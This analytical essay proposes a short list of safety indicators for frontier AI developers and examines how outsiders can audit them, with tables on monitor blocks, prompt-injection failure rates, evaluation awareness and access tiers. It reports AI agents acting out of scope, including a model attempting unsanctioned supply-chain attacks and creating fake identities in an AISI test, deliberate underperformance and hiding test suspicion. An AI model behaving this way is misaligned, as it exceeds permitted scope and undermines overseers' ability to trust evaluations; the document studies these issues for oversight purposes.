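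These tests exclude some measures that sound attractive, such as the share of computing power used for safety work. Anthropic calculated that this share was about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12% for research driven by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic called these estimates conservative and cautioned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing.

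Publishing the share of computing spent on safety is harmless, but two teams could easily disagree about whether a test of hacking ability counts as safety work. A developer could also raise the share by running its safety experiments inefficiently. And if safety computing doubled while total computing tripled, the share would fall from 6% to 4% despite the additional safety research.

### Five candidates

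The table gives a definition and a recent value for each of five possible indicators. The values for OpenAI's models come from its card for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Recent published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability against experts | Model's score on a hazardous-knowledge test with safeguards off | Experts' score on the same test | 57.8% for a pre-release Astra, against 22.1% for virologists |
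| Safeguard failure | Scenarios in which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts | All scenarios tested | 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra |
| Unauthorised internal actions | Confirmed unauthorised actions by agents | Hours or decisions of agent use, with the share monitored | Nearest figure: Anthropic's monitor blocked 1 in 47,000 decisions |
| AI's share of AI research | Research work that AI leads | All research work measured | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 |
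| Evaluation awareness | Test runs in which the model voices suspicion | All test runs | 9.6% for Astra in simulated coding tasks |

### Capability and safeguards

OpenAI uses a comparison with experts to decide whether a model is High in biology. The simplest way to report such a comparison would be as a ratio, but the ratio depends on which experts are chosen. SecureBio's score of 57.8% for Astra is 2.6 times the virologists' average, but only 1.9 times OpenAI's 31% threshold, which reflects a better-than-average virologist. A developer that wanted a less alarming figure could therefore choose stronger experts.

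The ratio's maximum also depends on the experts' average score. A perfect model would have a ratio of about 4.5 if the experts average 22.1%, but only about 1.7 if they average 60%. Developers should therefore report both the model's and the experts' scores, and describe the experts, instead of giving the ratio.

A developer could lower the model's score by making little effort to elicit its abilities, or the model could underperform deliberately. An outside tester with full access makes it much harder for the developer to lower the score this way, but may not catch deliberate underperformance by the model. This indicator is still one of the two best candidates because reports already contain most of the information it needs, and a score without the questions gives an attacker little help.

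The other indicator is the rate of safeguard failure. Its definition has to include the number of attempts, but using the same number isn't enough to make results comparable. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 20.0% within 15 prompt-injection attempts, while OpenAI's card for Astra reported 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts. Gray Swan was involved in both tests, so the difference probably comes from the attacks or the settings.

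Both tests included Sol, so it can still serve as a reference point. Astra's rate of 8.5% is about a third of Sol's in one test, and Opus 5's rate of 2.0% is a tenth of Sol's in the other. This suggests that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra, though a different set of attacks might affect each model differently. Drawing that conclusion from the raw percentages alone would be risky.

A shared set of attacks would make results comparable, but developers would train their models against it. The best compromise is for an outside body to hold the attacks, replace some of them each time, and retest at least one older model so readers can see whether the new set is harder. Developers should also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with the same safeguards on, because an agent that refuses to open any email is very hard to attack through email but can't do email tasks.

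### What agents do inside the company

Developers' own agents now do a lot of work with access to internal systems. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an online monitor checked every action there before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions Anthropic analysed. That implies over 21,000 blocks among the month's more than one billion decisions.

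Some of the 21,000 blocks may have been false alarms, and the monitor may have missed real violations. A second system checks transcripts for problems afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts, or one or two per thousand, and passes about 50 of the most serious to staff. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so staff see about one in every one to two million through this route.

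Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three variables that Anthropic uses to judge its oversight: coverage, latency (how quickly the monitor acts) and escalation rate. It omits how often the monitor catches a real violation. Without that measure, a company with poor monitoring looks safer than one with good monitoring because it finds fewer problems.

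Testers could estimate a monitor's catch rate by planting violations. If one company confirms 90 unauthorised actions with a monitor that catches 90% of planted ones, it has probably had about 100. If another confirms only 45 but its monitor catches 30%, it has probably had about 150. These estimates assume that real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones, but they may be harder.

The rate per decision also depends on how agents divide their work, so if they start splitting each step into two smaller ones, it halves although their behaviour is the same. A rate per hour of agent use would be less sensitive to this, though faster agents do more in an hour. It would help if developers published the raw count beside the rate and stated what share of all internal use the monitor covers, since Anthropic's 100% applies to its most-used platform.

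This candidate needs the most work, because companies would have to agree on what counts as unauthorised. It may also be the most valuable, since it covers real behaviour rather than test behaviour. A common reporting period is feasible, as the nonprofit METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks.

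### How much of its research does Claude lead?

If AI does more of the work of building AI, progress may speed up while people understand less of it. In the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In September, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

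Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. Nothing it measured had reached AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, the collaborating level.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that developers have no standard method. Some of the rise could have come from a newer Claude rating Claude's contribution more generously, or more accurately, than an older one did. Anthropic could test this by rating both months' records with the same model and having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers. With a sample of 400 records, the 26% would have a margin of error of about four points.

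The boundary between levels can also exaggerate a change. If many tasks are just below AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could move them all to AL4 at once.

The denominator has a deeper problem. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes the work a company does. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and Claude then makes it easy to add 35 minor ones that nobody would have bothered with. Claude now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, without taking over any of the original work. METR (2026) raised a similar concern about counting lines of code, since AI may write more verbose code than people, and some of it may be barely useful.

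The index also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74, treating the shares as shares of working time). Claude's help with the remaining work could add much more. But tasks that people still do can hold up the rest, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

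Forecasts from the index need similar caution. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. The February and August values alone can't establish the shape of the curve. A straight line through them, from 1% to 26%, reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches about 92%. Monthly values would soon show which is closer.

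Anthropic has reason to want a high share, which advertises Claude to customers and investors, but also reason to want a low one, because a high share could support calls for stricter safeguards. These incentives don't fully offset each other, so the rating rules need to be public. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing the figures and to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

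### OpenAI's measure, and the question of speed

Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI published its own update in early September. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

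OpenAI's milestone measures how large a task AI can handle, while Anthropic's index measures how much of the company's work AI leads. A developer could pass OpenAI's milestone and still use the system for very little of its research. Readers can't tell from these figures which company has automated more.

Help Net Security reported a more informative OpenAI figure: over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. But this figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks and needed help with 31 of those, they finished only 29 of the 100 on their own.

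METR tried to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic directly by comparing how quickly the company's models improved on a combined index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. It found that they improved 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

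This is closer to the question in Anthropic's policy, which is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. However, the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If a normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR got its higher figure by including models that Anthropic hadn't released.

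Staff's own estimates are much larger. In informal Slack polls, employees with Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In a separate survey, METR (2026) explained that such answers about speed probably overstate the value AI adds, because people spend some of the saved time on tasks that AI does well but that weren't worth doing before.

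Researchers have also suggested tracking how much research spending goes to capital rather than staff, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert human control. The spending measure has the advantage of using company accounts that auditors already check, but a rise in chip prices would change it even if no research had been automated.

For now, reports should give both the share of work that AI leads and an estimate of acceleration, because either one alone could mislead badly. They should label both provisional. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a further report in early November on the company's pace of progress and where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also defended withholding details of what drives the speed-up, arguing that they could help competitors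 go faster. That argument doesn't apply to the overall figures, which Anthropic has already let METR publish.

### Why evaluation awareness is different

Evaluation awareness affects how much weight to give nearly every test of behaviour, but it is a weaker candidate for the list because the published values depend heavily on the test. Astra's rate was 9.6% in OpenAI's coding tasks, compared with about half of Apollo Research's samples at the highest reasoning effort. Some tests look much more artificial than others, and a model that thinks for longer has more opportunity to say it suspects a test.

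This indicator is also the easiest of the five to improve without making anything safer. A developer could train the model not to mention its suspicions, and the rate would fall to zero while the model behaved the same way. Setting a target for this rate would be harmful because it would encourage developers to remove one of the few visible signs of the problem.

A somewhat better method is to ask the model directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Opus 4.8. But the result depends on which transcripts the testers choose, and a model could deliberately give wrong answers.

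Developers should report evaluation awareness with each behavioural test, as one of that test's known weaknesses, rather than as an indicator that every report carries. "No attacks in 500 runs, and in 240 of them the model wrote that it might be in a test" is much more useful than separate totals for attacks and suspicion across the whole report.

### The case against a short list

Critics of short lists can point to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a developer has ten equally safe snapshots of a model, and each snapshot's score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. If the developer releases the snapshot with the best score, that score will overstate the model's safety by 4.6 points on average. Training directly on similar tests could produce a much larger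 gap. Staff may also neglect dangers that aren't on the list, because nobody will ask about them at the next launch.

A short list could also create false comfort. Most people won't read a 30,000-word system card, but they will look at four or five numbers, and if all of them improve, many will conclude that the model is safe. A long report with awkward caveats at least makes that conclusion harder to reach. Legislators might even treat good numbers as a reason to require nothing else.

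The list would also reflect the dangers people knew about when they wrote it. OpenAI built its honeypot test only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Accounting has a similar problem. American companies typically have to value patents they developed themselves at zero, however much they are worth, so investors can read a balance sheet correctly and still miss a large part of a technology company's assets.

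A fixed list of indicators would stop developers from choosing their headline metrics after seeing the results, as they do now. Developers could still optimise for the list, but outsiders would know which numbers to distrust and could test them with new material. For example, retesting the chosen snapshot on fresh questions would remove the 4.6-point illusion. Such retesting works for dangerous capability and safeguard failure, where an outside body can keep the questions and attacks secret, but not for evaluation awareness, because a developer can hide the signs of it without knowing anything about the test.

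The reply about new dangers is only partly convincing. Broad counts of real events are better than named tests at catching surprises. A count of unauthorised actions would have included the attack on Hugging Face even if nobody had imagined such an attack, provided that OpenAI's monitoring noticed it. But a danger that leaves no trace in the logs would still go uncounted, and revising the list each year helps only after someone has spotted the problem. These limits are a good reason to keep the long report and to let developers add new tests whenever they need to.

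No design fully answers the objection about false comfort, but the objection is a strong reason not to combine the indicators into one safety score. If a developer averaged them, a fall in successful prompt injections could offset a rise in unauthorised actions by its own agents, and the score would not show the rise.

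## How can outsiders check what a report says?

A developer's figures can be wrong even if it reports every indicator on the list with its full measurement basis. How much outsiders can check depends mainly on what the developer lets them see. The table lists five checks, starting with the one that needs the least access.

| Check | Access needed | What it can confirm | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
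| Consistency of the text | The published report | The numbers agree with each other | A miscalculation, or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence |
| Rerunning a public test | The released model | Other people get a similar score | A claim that the model can't do something |
| Running a private test | The released model, or an earlier version with its filters off | A result extends to new material | A broad claim of good behaviour |
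| Inspecting transcripts and withheld details | The developer's files | The score reflects what the model did | A score inflated by grader errors, cheating or leaked questions |
| Auditing the process | Staff, records and internal systems | The developer ran the tests it describes and reported all of them | A claim that a threshold came before the result |

The first check, which anyone can do, is to redo the report's arithmetic. OpenAI's length penalty on HealthBench Professional is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 before the penalty, with answers averaging 3,185 characters, so the penalty is 1.47 × 1,185/500, or about 3.5 points. That gives an adjusted score of 64.7, which matches the card. But the scores from OpenAI's first run of this test, which was misconfigured, could have passed the same check.

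Readers can also compare how strongly a developer states related claims in different places. In its safety overview, OpenAI says it has "not seen evidence" that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Later in the full card, it makes the much stronger claim that its evaluations indicate Astra "is not able" to do this. A LessWrong post, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects that the card's claims about this inability seem unjustified.

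Rerunning a public test is more informative when the outsider gets a higher score than the developer did. A higher score suggests that the developer underestimated the model. SecureBio's retest of o3, for example, suggested that OpenAI had underestimated progress in virology. A lower score may only mean that the outsider had a worse harness. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails on the commercial product hide the model's full ability from testers, and that usage limits may leave them with too few runs.

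A developer can't have trained its model on the questions in a private test. Such a test can refute a claim that a model always stays within its permitted scope, since one clear counterexample is enough. It is less useful for confirming a particular figure in the developer's report, because the developer got that figure from different questions.

Transcripts can show why a model behaved as it did. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) read Astra's private reasoning, it found that the model had judged part of its environment to be fake because it mistook a code of the correct length, 64 characters, for one of 63.

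Rare misbehaviour is hard to check by reading transcripts. If an outsider reads n transcripts that the grader passed and finds nothing wrong, the rate of missed misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, the grader flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of tasks. To rule out that the grader missed as many cases as it flagged, an outsider would have to read almost 4,800 passed transcripts and find nothing wrong.

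Reading the transcripts a developer hands over also won't reveal runs the developer left out. To find those, an auditor needs the logs of every run, and probably needs to talk to the staff who ran them.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things that evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. They define three levels that combine access and information.

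| Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: the evaluator sends questions and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
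| White-box: the evaluator can examine all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels correspond to the standards it mentions. Even black-box access can be quite informative. Developers can let evaluators query a version of the model trained without refusals, and evaluators can use its written reasoning to help distinguish a real limit from apparent underperformance. With access to the model's internals, they can also look for dangerous abilities that questioning alone may not reveal.

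Even full access to a model doesn't show an evaluator how the company uses it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide in a company's safety and security claims.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | Whether claims about that system hold up, assuming the company's information is accurate |
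| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk as a whole, including internal use and security |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Similar conclusions, with more confidence |
| AAL-4 | Continuous evidence, gathered in ways that can withstand deception | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant |

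Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. The best current assessments already reach it, so developers and auditors could start without inventing new methods. But an AAL-1 audit of a newly released model could miss most of the risk from the thousands of agents a developer runs internally. The auditor also depends on the company for much of the evidence.

AAL-2 partly addresses both problems, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. This limit makes sense because audits cost more at higher levels and these companies have the most capable models. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, though this doesn't make their description of the levels less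 useful.

### Two accounts of the Astra tests

AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI summarised the results in its system card of 3 September. AISI announced its own findings on 28 September. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised test in full.

The model's task was a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. Its instructions specified which systems were in scope, and the internet seemed reachable. AISI tested whether the model would attack an open-source software project outside the exercise to reach its target. Everything was simulated, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

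| | OpenAI's card | AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the test | An early version | A later version with a more realistic simulation |
| Result with standard instructions | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 29% of runs, total not stated |
| What the figure counts | "This behavior", following a list of malicious actions | Attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside project |
| Result when the instructions put everything unlisted out of scope | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | 4 of 49 runs (8%), in ten selected scenarios |
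| Same ten scenarios, standard instructions | Not given | 26 of 50 runs (52%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard instructions | Not given | 6% |

AISI's percentage is more than twice the one OpenAI reported, but the two may not count the same thing. If OpenAI's 60 runs include lesser actions, such as creating a fake identity, fewer than 60 reached the stage that AISI counts, and the real gap is wider. If they include only successful attacks, adding the blocked attempts would narrow the gap.

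The simulation also changed. AISI says that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation was a problem in early versions of the test, including the one behind the card's results. If Astra attacked only because it had noticed that the targets were fake, a more realistic simulation should have lowered the rate. The higher rate is only weak evidence against that explanation, because it is unclear what the first figure counts.

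With stricter instructions, the gap looks even wider, at 0.4% in the card and 8% in AISI's results, but AISI's figure comes from the ten scenarios, out of 100, in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. If the other 90 had produced no attacks, the overall rate would have been about 0.8%, close to the card's figure. AISI doesn't report a result for those 90 under the stricter instructions, so the overall rate could be higher.

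Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra "completed" an attack in 29.2% of runs, but AISI's figure also includes attempts that the project's simulated maintainer blocked. Souly and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound for this test because some runs used up their budget before the model got as far as attempting an attack.

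The comparison with Sol matters most for OpenAI's claims about Astra. In the safety overview, OpenAI says Astra is "better aligned" than Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". In AISI's test, Astra tried to attack an outside project more than four times as often as Sol. The card has no figure for Sol on this test, and the overview doesn't mention AISI's results. OpenAI may not have had the comparison on 3 September. It updated the card on 29 September, the day after AISI's announcement, but the change log lists no revision to the AISI results.

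AISI's report refutes OpenAI's claim as a general statement about scope, but not the results of the tests behind it. Astra's clean record in OpenAI's honeypot test can still be correct, because the models faced a different temptation there. Astra's rate in AISI's test may be higher partly because it was better able to reach the final stage. Astra also mentioned signs of simulation more often than Sol, and AISI can't say how much of the increase this explains.

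OpenAI deserves some credit for stating plainly in the card that Astra created fake identities and tried to get malicious code accepted. But someone who read only the card would not have known that this behaviour had become more common since the previous model.

### Who sets the terms?

AISI is a government body, but many of the best-known outside evaluators are small nonprofits that need the developer's cooperation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to test Astra in five business days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

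Limited access can also rule out the most useful comparison. Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing, but it had no access to the reasoning of Sol, the model Astra replaced. It had to compare Astra's rate of evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead. At the same reasoning effort, the rates were 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Readers still don't know whether Astra's rate was higher than Sol's.

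Evaluators have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but acknowledges that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship". It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR disclosed all of this itself, and most of the reports in Staufer and colleagues' survey disclosed less. Such ties would be difficult to avoid completely, because the people who know enough to evaluate these models have often worked with the people who build them.

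Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They also recommend new ways to pay for audits, and standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor.

An independent finding can still go out of date. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's most advanced cyber test in just over five hours. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had tighter safeguards. That reply is relevant to the risk from ordinary users, but it doesn't contradict AISI's finding about what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically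 when those conditions change.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has a reason to avoid embarrassing a partner, even though it may not need Anthropic's money.

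The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

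| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs approval to publish, so its silence may not mean agreement. METR can publish its conclusions without approval, and can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

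Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had called for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about both redactions and limits on access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. That should help, but an employee with bad news might still want a guarantee of privacy.

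OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, and an audit of a company's process depends on such conversations.

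### Why developers limit access

Developers worry about leaks of trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the model's word probabilities could work out its size and parts of its design. Someone who assesses several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Security is another concern, because a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack. Evaluators can also cause harm by accident. During one of AISI's routine cyber tests, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed its security. Finally, supervising outsiders takes staff time.

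Charnock and colleagues borrow several methods from other industries that have dealt with similar problems. A company can give auditors temporary accounts, record what they open, and have them read sensitive documents in a secure room on site. It can let them analyse a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the model. Appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms such as AEF-1 would reduce the burden on staff. Anthropic already separates METR's embedded team from the METR researchers who work with the company on other projects.

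These arrangements make leaks less likely, but they don't settle what to do when a trade secret is evidence about risk. OpenAI, for example, says it is "quite confident" that changes to Astra's architecture don't explain the model's greater control over its written reasoning. An evaluator without access to the architecture would have difficulty checking a claim like that, and METR doesn't have that access at Anthropic. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval.
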